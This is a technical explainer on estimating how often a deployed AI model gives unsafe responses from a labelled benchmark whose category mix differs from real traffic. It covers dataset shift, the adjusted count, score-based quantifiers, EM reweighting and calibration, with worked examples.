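# Estimating how often a deployed AI model behaves unsafely from a labelled benchmark whose category mix differs from real traffic

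## What a benchmark score measures and what a deployment rate is

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and a rule for labelling an AI model's responses as safe or unsafe. Developers run the model on the prompts and report the share of responses labelled unsafe, which is the benchmark score. A deployment rate is the share of unsafe responses among those the model gives real users. Anyone deciding whether to release a model or keep it in service needs some idea of its deployment rate, but a benchmark score is much easier to get.

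In machine learning, quantification methods use a smaller labelled collection to estimate how common a class is in a large unlabelled one, even when the class is much rarer in one than in the other. A quantification method for safety would use a labelled benchmark to estimate the rate of unsafe responses in unlabelled traffic. The standard methods make the strong assumption that unsafe responses look the same in the benchmark and the traffic, that safe responses do too, and that only the proportions differ.

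### Why a 50% failure rate is not a forecast

A model's benchmark score depends on which prompts the benchmark's makers wrote or picked, including how many are about weapons, how many about self-harm and how many about nothing dangerous. Suppose a model responds unsafely to 60% of difficult self-harm prompts and to one in 10,000 ordinary requests. It fails about 50% of the time on a benchmark with five difficult prompts for every ordinary one, and about 30% of the time on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. If one in 1,000 requests from real users is a difficult self-harm prompt and the rest are ordinary, about 0.07% of the model's responses in use are unsafe.

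Makers of safety benchmarks also seek out difficult prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a recent model, gives results on a benchmark of cases from real use that existing models had not yet handled well. OpenAI introduced this benchmark because an easier set no longer left much room for improvement, and the card warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic".

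*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports both benchmark rates and traffic rates for GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model. The last column below is the benchmark rate divided by the traffic rate.

| Category | Unsafe on difficult prompts | Unsafe per 100,000 responses in traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
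| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 61 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | none |

No single factor converts the benchmark percentages into the traffic rates. The model failed more often on violence than on sexual content in the benchmark, but in traffic unsafe sexual content was eight times as common as unsafe violent content. The model had no failures on the benchmark for non-violent wrongdoing, but it had some in real use. The figures differ partly because the benchmark percentages are shares of prompts within one category, while the traffic rates are shares of all responses, most of which have nothing to do with violence or harassment. The rest of the difference comes from the benchmark's deliberate use of hard cases, and the published figures do not separate the two effects.

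The evidence is mixed on whether relative improvements on a benchmark carry over to real traffic, even if levels do not. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports on an update to the GPT-5 model behind ChatGPT. On difficult test conversations about self-harm, the share of responses falling short of the company's standard dropped from 23% to 9%, a cut of about 61%, and OpenAI estimated a 65% cut in real traffic. On test conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, the share dropped from 73% to 8%, a cut of 89%, but the estimated cut in real traffic was again 65%. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, recommend calling a benchmark result an observed frequency rather than a probability.

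### The quantity wanted

Write P for the benchmark and Q for the traffic, and use the same letters for their probability distributions. The label Y is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The quantity wanted is

θ = Q(Y = 1),

the probability that a response drawn at random from the traffic is unsafe. Its counterpart P(Y = 1) is the benchmark's failure rate.

The value of θ is undefined until we specify what to count, the period, the product and the definition of "unsafe".

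A rate can differ several-fold depending on whether you count users or messages. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, but 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the estimates were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The share of users is higher because a user counts if any one of their messages qualifies. These figures describe what the conversations were about, not how often responses were unsafe, but the same arithmetic applies. If each response independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsafe, a user who received 100 responses would have about a 1% chance of seeing at least one unsafe response.

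Rates also change over time, so a rate measured in March may not hold in April. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4 between the seventh and the twenty-first day after release. They found that the rate for the median category varied more between weeks of one model's deployment than between one model and the next. OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions and other settings during those periods, so users' habits may not explain all of the variation.

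The figures cover ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They leave out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and direct calls to the model from other companies' software. The unsafe rate in any of those could be higher or lower. A product also includes safeguards outside the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 0.056% of that model's responses would potentially violate the harassment policy, compared with 17.8% on the difficult prompts. The estimate is for the model alone, and OpenAI expects a lower rate in the actual service, where those safeguards also operate.

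The definition is probably the hardest of these to pin down. When psychiatrists and psychologists rated responses to serious mental-health situations for OpenAI, they agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Those were difficult cases, and raters would surely agree far more often about ordinary traffic. But when the rate is a few in 10,000, a small number of disputed responses can double or halve it. Definitions can also vary by user. OpenAI applies stricter limits for people under 18, including on sexual content and emotional reliance, so a response that is safe for an adult can be unsafe for a teenager. Its policies, graders and test sets also change over time, which is why the GPT-6 Astra card cautions against comparing its scores with those in older cards.

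### Labels, categories and the judge

The label Y is easy to confuse with the category C, which records what a request is about. A question about suicide can get a careful, safe response, and a question about cleaning a bathroom can get one that recommends a poisonous mixture. The share of traffic about self-harm is therefore not the share of responses that are unsafe about self-harm. The two are connected by

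θ = Σ Q(C = c) × Q(Y = 1 | C = c),

where the sum runs over all categories c, ordinary harmless requests included. Each term multiplies a category's share of traffic by the unsafe rate within it. For the invented model above, that is 0.001 × 0.6 + 0.999 × 0.0001, or about 0.0007. The same identity holds for the benchmark with P in place of Q. The makers fix the category shares P(C = c) directly, and by picking hard prompts they also raise the unsafe rates within categories.

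An estimator does not see Y in the traffic. It sees features, written X, which can be the full text of a response, an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the text), or only the output of a judge. A judge is a classifier or language model that marks responses safe or unsafe, and some judges also give a score. Write Ŷ = 1 when the judge flags a response as unsafe. Two numbers describe its reliability:

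- Sensitivity, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), is the share of unsafe responses that the judge flags.
- Specificity, P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 0), is the share of safe responses that it passes.

A grader's verdict can differ from the correct label. GPT-5.5 scored worse on hate than its predecessor, but OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. The traffic rates that Williams and colleagues report are also based on verdicts, from a GPT-5 model with written grading instructions. The researchers had validated these graders but did not treat them as perfect. The table above therefore gives flagged shares, and how closely these approximate θ depends on the graders' accuracy.

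### Three ways in which traffic can differ from a benchmark

Dataset shift is the general term for a difference between the distribution behind the labelled data and the distribution of interest. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, sort such differences by splitting the joint distribution of features and labels in two equivalent ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y) × P(X | Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X).

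The type of shift depends on which of these pieces stay the same between P and Q.

Under prior shift, the share of each label differs between two datasets, but the distribution of features within each label is the same. For example, half of the responses in a benchmark might be unsafe, compared with one in 1,000 in traffic, while the unsafe responses have the same distribution of features in both, as do the safe responses. Prior shift is also called label shift, target shift or class-prior change.

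Under covariate shift, the distribution of features differs between the benchmark and traffic, but the probability of each label given the features stays the same. Traffic contains far more medical advice than the benchmark, but a response with given features is equally likely to be unsafe in both.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between features and label. It occurs, for example, when a benchmark's labels follow the rules for adults but the traffic comes from teenagers, to whom stricter rules apply.

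| | Label shares, P(Y) | Features, P(X) | Features within a label, P(X \| Y) | Label given features, P(Y \| X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior shift | change | change | fixed | changes |
| Covariate shift | may change | change | change | fixed |
| Concept shift | change | fixed | change | changes |

The table follows the conventions of González and colleagues, and some of its entries are their choices. For example, the distribution of the features, P(X), may also change in real cases of concept shift, but they hold it fixed because otherwise nothing would carry over from the labelled data.

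The last entry in the row for prior shift follows from Bayes' rule, even though the meaning of unsafe has not changed. Under that rule, the odds that a response is unsafe equal the odds before anyone looks at it, multiplied by how many times more often its features occur among unsafe responses than among safe ones. Say some feature is 20 times as common among unsafe responses as among safe ones. On a benchmark that is half unsafe, a response with that feature has odds of 20 to 1 of being unsafe, a probability of about 95%. In traffic where one response in 1,000 is unsafe, the odds are 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%. A judge whose scores are accurate probabilities on the benchmark will therefore overstate the probability that a response in this traffic is unsafe.

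Which shift has occurred depends partly on what X is. If X is the whole text and the text always determines the label, P(Y | X) stays fixed when the proportions change, so a change in proportions alone can count as both prior shift and covariate shift. González and colleagues avoid this overlap by requiring that P(X | Y) change under covariate shift. The distinction matters much more when X is only a judge's verdict. Under prior shift, the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in traffic as on the benchmark. Under covariate shift, the fraction of flagged responses that are truly unsafe is the same in both, and so is the fraction of passed responses that are truly unsafe. If the unsafe rate changes and the judge is informative but imperfect, these two conditions cannot both hold, so an estimator that assumes one will generally be wrong under the other.

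### What a quantifier needs

A quantifier is a method that estimates the share of each class in an unlabelled set. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2021) gives the example of opinions on Twitter, where a researcher usually wants to know what fraction of posts is positive, not whether a particular post is. The obvious method, classifying every item and counting, carries the classifier's errors into the total, and it tends to do worse the more the class shares differ from those in the labelled data. A quantifier can do better without classifying every item correctly, as long as it can estimate the net effect of the errors on the total.

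The method needs two sets of responses to estimate the deployment rate. The first is the labelled benchmark responses, which show how the features are distributed among safe and among unsafe responses. The second is a set of unlabelled responses from the target traffic, with the same features. If those features are a judge's verdicts, the same judge must produce them for both sets.

Estimating θ requires data from traffic as well as the benchmark. Two companies could offer the same model, one to schools and one to security researchers, and get identical benchmark results but very different unsafe rates in deployment. The benchmark's own unsafe share would be a good estimate of θ only if the benchmark and traffic were random samples from the same source, and González and colleagues treat reporting that share as a trivial baseline. Before release, however, the new model has not written any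 responses to its users. A developer can wait for this data or approximate it by deployment simulation, in which the new model writes the next response in real past conversations.

Suppose a developer has a benchmark of 1,000 labelled responses, of which 500 are unsafe. On this benchmark, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, so it flags 450 of the unsafe responses and 10 of the safe ones. The developer then runs the same judge over 10 million unlabelled responses from the product's traffic, and it flags 2.5% of them, or 250,000. The benchmark's 50% does not estimate θ, for the reasons above. The 2.5% is more relevant because it comes from the product's traffic, but it still isn't θ, since some of the flagged responses are safe and some of the 9,750,000 others are unsafe. The adjusted count, the simplest of the standard corrections, estimates θ from the three rates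 0.90, 0.98 and 0.025, assuming the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in traffic as on the benchmark.

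## Correcting the flagged share for the judge's errors

The adjusted count is the unsafe rate that would produce the flagged share seen in traffic, given how often the judge makes each kind of error. In the running example, the flagged share is 2.5%.

### Deriving the adjusted count

Every flagged response is either an unsafe one that the judge caught or a safe one that it flagged by mistake. By the law of total probability, the flagged share of traffic is

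Q(Ŷ = 1) = θ × Q(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1) + (1 − θ) × Q(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0).

This is true of any judge and any traffic, but it has three unknowns: θ and the two rates at which the judge flags unsafe and safe responses in traffic. Nobody can measure those two rates without labels from traffic. The benchmark does have labels, so the next step borrows the rates from there:

Q(Ŷ = 1) = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

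Prior shift enters the derivation at this substitution and nowhere else. Only θ is now unknown, and solving for it gives the adjusted count:

θ = (Q(Ŷ = 1) − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The numerator is the flagged share minus the share the judge would flag if every response were safe. The divisor is Youden's J, the rate at which the judge flags unsafe responses minus the rate at which it flags safe ones. In the example, the judge would flag 2% of responses if all were safe, but it flagged 2.5%. Dividing the difference of 0.5 percentage points by a J of 0.88 gives an unsafe rate of about 0.57%.

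Counting responses gives the same result. An unsafe rate of 0.57% means about 56,800 unsafe responses in 10 million. The judge correctly flags 90% of them, about 51,100, and wrongly flags 2% of the 9.94 million safe ones, about 198,900. Together these make up the 250,000 flags observed. About four in five flags in traffic are therefore false alarms, although 98% of the judge's flags on the benchmark were correct.

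If J is zero, the judge flags safe and unsafe responses at the same rate. The flagged share then doesn't depend on θ, and the formula divides by zero. A judge that does worse than chance is still usable, because J and the numerator are both negative and their signs cancel.

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) traces the two-label version of the formula back at least to Gart and Buck in 1966. Epidemiologists know it from Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of a disease's prevalence. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study estimated the test's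 sensitivity at 0.941 and its specificity at 0.969. With those values, the formula lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%.

Forman's *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification* (2005) compared the raw and adjusted counts on 21 text-classification tasks, varying the make-up of the training and test sets separately. When 20% of the test set was positive, the adjusted count approached 20% as the number of positive training examples grew, but the raw count did not.

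### What has to carry over

The substitution requires only that a fixed judge's error rates carry over from the benchmark to real traffic. Prior shift is a stronger assumption that implies this, as Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) prove in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*.

The error rates can stay the same even if the features change, so constant error rates are a weaker condition than constant features. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, call this condition weak prior shift and prove that it is enough for the estimate to converge on the true rate as both samples grow, provided J is not zero. For example, unsafe responses in traffic could be longer than those in the benchmark, or more often in Spanish, and the adjusted count would still work as long as the judge caught 90% of them.

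That is somewhat reassuring, but a judge that reads Spanish badly will probably not catch 90% of the unsafe responses in Spanish. The condition concerns the judge's average performance on the responses under each label, and that average can change when the mix of responses changes. It can also change if a different model wrote the responses, since a judge's errors may differ between models.

Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, proves that the adjusted count is Fisher consistent under prior shift, meaning that it returns exactly the right answer when given the whole population instead of a sample. This holds for any classifier whose output is at all related to the label. Tasche treats Fisher consistency as a minimum requirement, because an estimator without it can stay wrong no matter how much data is used.

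The guarantee covers only the stated kind of shift. Tasche also considers a looser kind, in which the features of safe and unsafe responses may both change as long as the ratio of each feature's frequency among unsafe responses to its frequency among safe ones stays fixed. Tasche gives a counterexample showing that the adjusted count is not Fisher consistent under this looser shift, so collecting more unlabelled responses would not fix the estimate.

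### More than two labels

A developer may want separate rates for several kinds of unsafe response, such as violent and sexual ones. Let q be the list of true label shares in traffic and v the list of verdict shares. The confusion matrix C has a column for each true label and a row for each verdict, and each entry is the share of responses with that label that receive that verdict. If C carries over from the benchmark, then

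v = C q, and so q = C⁻¹ v.

With two labels this is a pair of equations. In the example they are

0.025 = 0.90 × θ + 0.02 × (1 − θ)

0.975 = 0.10 × θ + 0.98 × (1 − θ).

The determinant of this matrix is 0.90 × 0.98 − 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.88, which is Youden's J. Dividing by J in the adjusted count is the two-label case of inverting the matrix.

The matrix has an inverse only if no column is a weighted combination of the others. If the judge gives violent and sexual unsafe responses the same mix of verdicts, their columns are identical and the developer cannot estimate the two rates separately. The developer can still merge the two labels and estimate the total. Lipton and colleagues say that the condition normally holds when the judge gives each verdict more often to responses with the matching label than to any others. A developer can check the condition on the benchmark before seeing any traffic.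 They also require every label that occurs in traffic to occur in the benchmark, because a kind of unsafe response that is missing from the benchmark has no column in the matrix.

A matrix that is close to having no inverse also causes trouble, because it magnifies small errors in the estimated rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge that sorts 1,000 papers into six grades from "strong reject" to "strong accept" and favours the middle ones. They estimated its confusion matrix from 200 labelled papers. The true number of "accept" papers was 200, while the judge's count averaged about 157 and the corrected count averaged 195. But the correction did not noticeably reduce the average error for "weak reject" and "strong accept", and in every grade the corrected counts varied more between runs than the judge's own. With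 six grades, the matrix has 36 entries, which is a lot to estimate from 200 labels.

### Five answers to one example

Lee and colleagues also compare five estimators by what each assumes. The five estimates for the running example fall between 0.57% and 50%.

| Method | What it assumes | Calculation | Estimate of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark rate | The unsafe share is the same in both places | 500 / 1,000 | 50% |
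| Raw flagged share | Misses and false alarms cancel out in traffic | 250,000 / 10,000,000 | 2.5% |
| Difference correction | The gap between unsafe share and flagged share is the same in both places | 0.025 + (0.50 − 0.46) | 6.5% |
| Carrying over P(Y \| Ŷ) | A flagged response is as likely to be unsafe in both places, and so is a passed one | 0.025 × 0.978 + 0.975 × 0.093 | 11.5% |
| Adjusted count | Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places | (0.025 − 0.02) / 0.88 | 0.57% |

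Unlike the first method, the second uses the traffic, but it doesn't correct for the judge's errors. For this judge, misses and false alarms cancel out only when one response in six is unsafe. At any lower rate the flagged share is too high, and if θ is 0.57% it is more than four times the true rate. Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, similarly concluded that raw counts from classifiers trained specially for counting can work if the positive class is about as common in the target data as in the training data.

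The difference correction comes from prediction-powered inference, a method for combining a few human labels with many machine predictions. It subtracts the judge's flagged share from the true unsafe share on labelled data and adds the difference to the flagged share in traffic. On the benchmark, the judge missed 50 unsafe responses and raised 10 false alarms, so its flagged share of 46% was 4 points too low. The correction adds those 4 points to the 2.5% flagged in traffic. But nearly all responses in traffic are safe, so the same judge would raise about 198,900 false alarms there and miss only about 5,700 unsafe responses. Its flagged share in traffic is already about 1.9 points too high, and the correction increases the error. The method would not have this problem if the labels were drawn from traffic.

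The fourth method assumes that flagged and passed responses are unsafe as often in traffic as they were on the benchmark, where 97.8% of flagged responses (450 of 460) and 9.3% of passed ones (50 of 540) were unsafe. Most of the error comes from the second figure. Applying it to the 9,750,000 responses that the judge passed in traffic gives about 900,000 undetected unsafe responses. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in traffic as on the benchmark, the real number is about 5,700.

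Both methods fail here because the quantities they take from the benchmark depend on how many unsafe responses its makers included. Suppose the makers had kept the 500 safe responses but only 50 of the unsafe ones, of which the judge caught 45. With the same judge and traffic, the difference correction gives 1.6% instead of 6.5%, and carrying over P(Y | Ŷ) gives 3.0% instead of 11.5%. The adjusted count still gives 0.57%, because sensitivity is measured only among unsafe responses and specificity only among safe ones.

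None of this proves that 0.57% is right. If each verdict implied the same chance that a response is unsafe in traffic as it does on the benchmark, the correct answer would be 11.5%, and the judge would be catching only about 21% of unsafe responses in traffic. Either rate could produce the flagged share of 2.5%. The adjusted count of 0.57% is preferable because those chances depend on the half-and-half split that the benchmark's makers chose, so there is no reason to expect them to be the same in traffic.

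The methods can rank quite differently when the labelled data are a random sample of the target population. *Comparing Correction Methods to Reduce Misclassification Bias* (Kloos, Meertens and colleagues, 2021) examines that situation for official statistics, where staff might label a small sample of satellite images and have an algorithm classify the rest. In one of its cases, the true rate was 50%, the classifier correctly identified 60% of one class and 70% of the other, and there were 1,000 labels. Carrying over P(Y | Ŷ) gave a typical error (root mean squared error) of 1.5 percentage points. The adjusted count's error was 5.0 points, no better than the uncorrected count's. The adjusted count was nearly unbiased, but dividing by a J of 0.3 made it very noisy. The adjusted count's advantage in the running example depends on the change in proportions.

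### The comparison under prior shift

Lee and colleagues tested the five estimators in a simulation where only the proportions change. They measured accuracy, the share of correct responses, instead of an unsafe rate, but the mathematics is the same. Their simulated judge accepts 90% of correct responses and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. They fixed the true accuracy in the test data at 0.5 and varied the accuracy in the labelled calibration data, which correspond to the benchmark, from 0.25 to 0.75. Each run had 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items, and they averaged over 10,000 runs per setting.

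Only the adjusted count stayed unbiased throughout. The settings determine the size of the other methods' biases. The table gives the estimate each method would produce with unlimited data. The correct answer is always 0.50.

| Method | Calibration accuracy 0.25 | Calibration accuracy 0.50 | Calibration accuracy 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration data alone | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Raw share the judge accepts | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
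| Difference correction | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Carrying over P(Y \| Ŷ) | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Adjusted count | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the middle column the two data sets have the same accuracy, and every method except the raw share is right. In the other columns, the difference correction and the carried-over probabilities are both biased towards the calibration accuracy. These shifts are mild by the standards of safety benchmarks. The calibration accuracy is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the test accuracy, whereas the unsafe share in the running example's benchmark is about 88 times the estimated share in traffic.

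The simulation gives the judge the same error rates in both data sets, so it confirms what follows from that assumption but is not evidence that real judges satisfy it. Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that researchers commonly use the same judge and the same prompt for both sets. This argument is rather weak, because the same judge can make more mistakes on harder material. They acknowledge that response length, style or the type of prompt could affect the judge's errors differently in the two sets.

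They also tried the correction on real verdicts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. With 10% of the human votes used for calibration, the correction removed most of the bias in six models' estimated win rates, but it did not always improve their ranking. When GPT-4.1 was the judge, the raw verdicts ranked all six correctly in 86% of random splits of the data, and the correction lowered this to 46%. When 40% of the votes went to calibration, the corrected ranking was right in 75% of splits and the raw ranking in 61%. Because the splits were random, the experiment tests the correction on a real judge's errors but not under a shift between the calibration data and the rest.

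### When the answer is below zero

The estimate of 0.57% depends heavily on the judge's specificity, which was calculated from 10 false alarms among the benchmark's 500 safe responses. With 8 false alarms, the specificity would be 0.984 and the estimate 1.0%. With 13, the specificity would be 0.974 and the estimate −0.11%.

The formula gives a negative rate when the judge flags a smaller share of traffic than of the benchmark's safe responses, and a rate above 1 when the flagged share of traffic exceeds the sensitivity. In either case, no value of θ could have produced the observed share with those error rates. The main explanations in Tasche (2017) are that the estimated error rates are inaccurate or that the change between the data sets was not a prior shift. The HIV survey's specificity estimate came from 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. A second false positive would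 have made the corrected prevalence about −1%.

The usual remedy is clipping, which replaces a negative estimate with 0 and an estimate above 1 with 1. Forman does this, as does Lee and colleagues' code. Since the true rate lies between 0 and 1, clipping always moves an impossible estimate closer to it. Vaz and colleagues add that without clipping, the estimate's variance can be infinite, because the estimated J may fall arbitrarily close to zero. With more than two labels, they replace an impossible list of shares with the nearest valid one. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* skips the inversion and searches directly for non-negative shares that sum to one and fit the observed verdicts.

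Traffic can contain unsafe responses even when the clipped estimate is 0%. With 13 false alarms on the benchmark, the developer would report 0% for 10 million responses, but with 10 false alarms the estimate would have been 0.57%. Clipping also distorts averages. If the estimates for two weeks are −0.2% and 0.4%, their mean is 0.1%, but clipping the first to zero raises the mean to 0.2%. A developer who tracks a low rate over time should therefore store the unclipped estimates and clip only after averaging.

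## Estimators that use the judge's scores instead of its verdicts

Many judges give each response a score, such as a number from 0 to 1, and flag the response if its score passes a cut-off. The adjusted count uses only these verdicts. Several other estimators use the scores, which can make the estimate much less noisy. They require prior shift to hold for the scores as well as the verdicts.

### What a verdict throws away

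Suppose the judge in the running example flags every response that scores above 0.5. Among the benchmark responses it flagged, 400 of the 450 unsafe ones and 1 of the 10 safe ones scored above 0.9. In traffic, 0.65% of responses score above 0.9 and 1.85% score between 0.5 and 0.9, so the judge flags 2.5% of traffic, as before.

| Score | Share of unsafe benchmark responses | Share of safe benchmark responses | Share of traffic | Chance of being unsafe in traffic |
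|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 80% | 0.2% | 0.65% | 70% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 10% | 1.8% | 1.85% | 3% |
| Below 0.5 | 10% | 98% | 97.5% | 0.06% |

The last column assumes prior shift and an unsafe rate of 0.57%. A score above 0.9 is 400 times as common among unsafe responses as among safe ones, while a score between 0.5 and 0.9 is less than six times as common. Anyone who sees only the verdicts has to give every flagged response the same chance of being unsafe, about 20%. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) attributes the statistical inefficiency of the confusion-matrix method to this loss of information. The adjusted count is a special case of that method.

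### Averaging the scores

The probabilistic adjusted count replaces each share in the adjusted count with an average score. Let m₁ be the average score of the benchmark's unsafe responses, m₀ that of its safe responses, and m the average score in traffic. Under prior shift m = θ m₁ + (1 − θ) m₀, so

θ = (m − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀).

If every score is 0 or 1, m₁ is the sensitivity, m₀ is one minus the specificity, and the formula is the ordinary adjusted count.

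For the running example, let each response's score be the unsafe share of its band on the benchmark, which is 0.998 for the top band, 0.847 for the middle one and 0.093 for the bottom one. The scores then average 0.89201 for unsafe benchmark responses, 0.10799 for safe ones and 0.11244 for traffic, so the estimate is (0.11244 − 0.10799) / (0.89201 − 0.10799), or 0.57%. Using the unadjusted traffic average, 11.2%, as the estimate is called probabilistic classify and count. Moreo (2025) notes in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that this method is accurate under covariate shift if the scores are well-calibrated probabilities.

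The adjusted version works even if the scores aren't probabilities. Vaz and colleagues prove that it can use any numerical function of a response, provided that the function's average differs between safe and unsafe responses and its distribution within each label is the same in the benchmark and in real traffic. The function could be a severity rating from 1 to 10.

A weakness at low rates is that almost all of the average score comes from safe responses. The estimate of 0.57% depends on a difference of 0.00445 between the average score in traffic and the average for safe benchmark responses. If safe responses scored 0.005 higher on average in traffic than on the benchmark, the estimate would roughly double.

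### Matching the whole distribution of scores

Two sets of scores can have the same average but very different distributions. Distribution matching compares the full distributions. Write f₁ and f₀ for the distributions of scores among the benchmark's unsafe and safe responses. Under prior shift, the scores in traffic follow the mixture

θ f₁ + (1 − θ) f₀.

The method looks for the θ whose mixture is closest to the scores observed in traffic.

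HDy, introduced in 2013, sorts the scores into bins and measures closeness by the Hellinger distance. If g(b) is the share of traffic in bin b, it picks the θ between 0 and 1 that minimises

√ Σ ( √(θ f₁(b) + (1 − θ) f₀(b)) − √g(b) )²,

where the sum runs over the bins. In the three-band example, an unsafe rate of 2% would put 1.8% of traffic in the top band, and a rate of zero would put 0.2% there. The observed share is 0.65%. At 0.57% the mixture matches all three bands exactly, because the example was built that way. Real data rarely allow a perfect match with three or more bins. With two bins, one for each verdict, the best match is the clipped adjusted count.

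DyS, from 2019, extends HDy to other distance measures and makes the number of bins tunable. That number matters because wide bins discard information, while narrow ones may each contain only a few benchmark responses.

Kernel methods estimate f₁ and f₀ without bins, by placing a small smooth bump at the score of each benchmark response and adding up the bumps. *Kernel Density Estimation for Multiclass Quantification* (2024) introduced one such method, KDEy, mainly for problems with more than two labels. In those problems, each response has several scores, and separate histograms lose the relationships between them.

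The usual bumps are bell curves, which extend below 0 and above 1, where no score can lie. This is a particular problem for confident judges, whose scores are mostly near 0 or 1. *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis* (Moreo, González and del Coz, 2026) instead places the bumps on a log-ratio scale, which for two labels means using the log-odds of the score. Log-odds become extreme near 0 and 1, so the method first pulls every score slightly towards the middle. Without this step, it failed badly on five of the paper's datasets.

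### Maximum likelihood by repeated reweighting

The maximum likelihood estimate is the θ under which the observed traffic scores are most probable. Maximum likelihood can be seen as distribution matching with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure of distance. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives a way to compute the estimate without estimating f₁ and f₀. The method uses expectation-maximisation (EM), which here alternates between guessing the missing labels and updating the estimate of θ.

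Let sᵢ be the probability, under benchmark conditions, that traffic response i is unsafe, and let p be the unsafe share of the benchmark. Starting from θ = p, each round has two steps:

1. Adjust each response's probability to the current θ: rᵢ = (θ/p) sᵢ / [ (θ/p) sᵢ + ((1 − θ)/(1 − p)) (1 − sᵢ) ].
2. Set the new θ to the average of all the rᵢ.

The first step applies Bayes' rule, using the current estimate for traffic in place of the benchmark's proportions. The running example uses only the verdicts, so sᵢ is 97.8% for every flagged response and 9.3% for every passed one.

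| Round | θ at the start | Chance that a flagged response is unsafe | Chance that a passed response is unsafe | New θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 97.8% | 9.3% | 11.5% |
| 2 | 11.5% | 85.4% | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 61.3% | 0.36% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 46.3% | 0.20% | 1.3% |
| Limit | 0.57% | 20.5% | 0.06% | 0.57% |

In round 1 the adjustment has no effect, because θ still equals p. The result, 11.5%, is therefore the estimate you get by using the benchmark's P(Y | Ŷ) unchanged. But if only 11.5% of traffic is unsafe, those probabilities are too high, and lowering them lowers the estimate again. The estimates converge to 0.57%, the same as the adjusted count, because a verdict contains no further information for maximum likelihood to use. With scores instead of verdicts, the two methods can give different answers.

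The estimate falls slowly as it nears its limit. After five rounds it is still 1.1%, nearly twice the limit, and after ten it is 0.69%. Saerens and colleagues needed at most five rounds in their artificial-data experiment, where the rates were between 10% and 90%. A developer who expects a rate far below the benchmark's should run more rounds until the estimate stops changing, or use a faster optimiser.

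*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) proves that the log-likelihood is concave, so any maximum the procedure reaches is a global one. Saerens and colleagues had warned that the procedure might stop at a local maximum. *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2021) shows that the maximum lies at an unsafe rate of exactly zero when the ratio f₁/f₀, averaged over the traffic, is 1 or less. For a judge that gives only verdicts, the adjusted count is zero or negative under the same condition.

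### Why maximum likelihood needs calibrated scores

Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the responses scored 0.8 are unsafe. The EM method treats each score as a probability, so it relies on calibration. On a benchmark that is half unsafe, a calibrated score of 0.978 is about 45 times as common among unsafe responses as among safe ones. Under prior shift, that ratio is the same in traffic.

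Small errors in the scores can change the maximum likelihood estimate a lot when unsafe responses are rare. If the judge gives every flagged response a score of 0.999 instead of the correct 0.978, the implied ratio rises from 45 to 999 and the estimate from 0.57% to 2.7%. If it gives them 0.97, the ratio falls to 32 and the estimate to zero. The probabilistic adjusted count stays at 0.57% in both cases, because the wrong scores change its benchmark averages too.

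The usual remedy is to recalibrate the scores on labelled responses that weren't used to train the judge. Temperature scaling, a popular method for neural networks, divides the log-odds by a single number, which moves all the scores toward or away from 50%. Alexandari and colleagues found that the average of the rescaled scores could still differ systematically from the true class shares, even on new data from the same source. They got better results by also adding a constant for each class. With two classes, this becomes Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an intercept to the log-odds.

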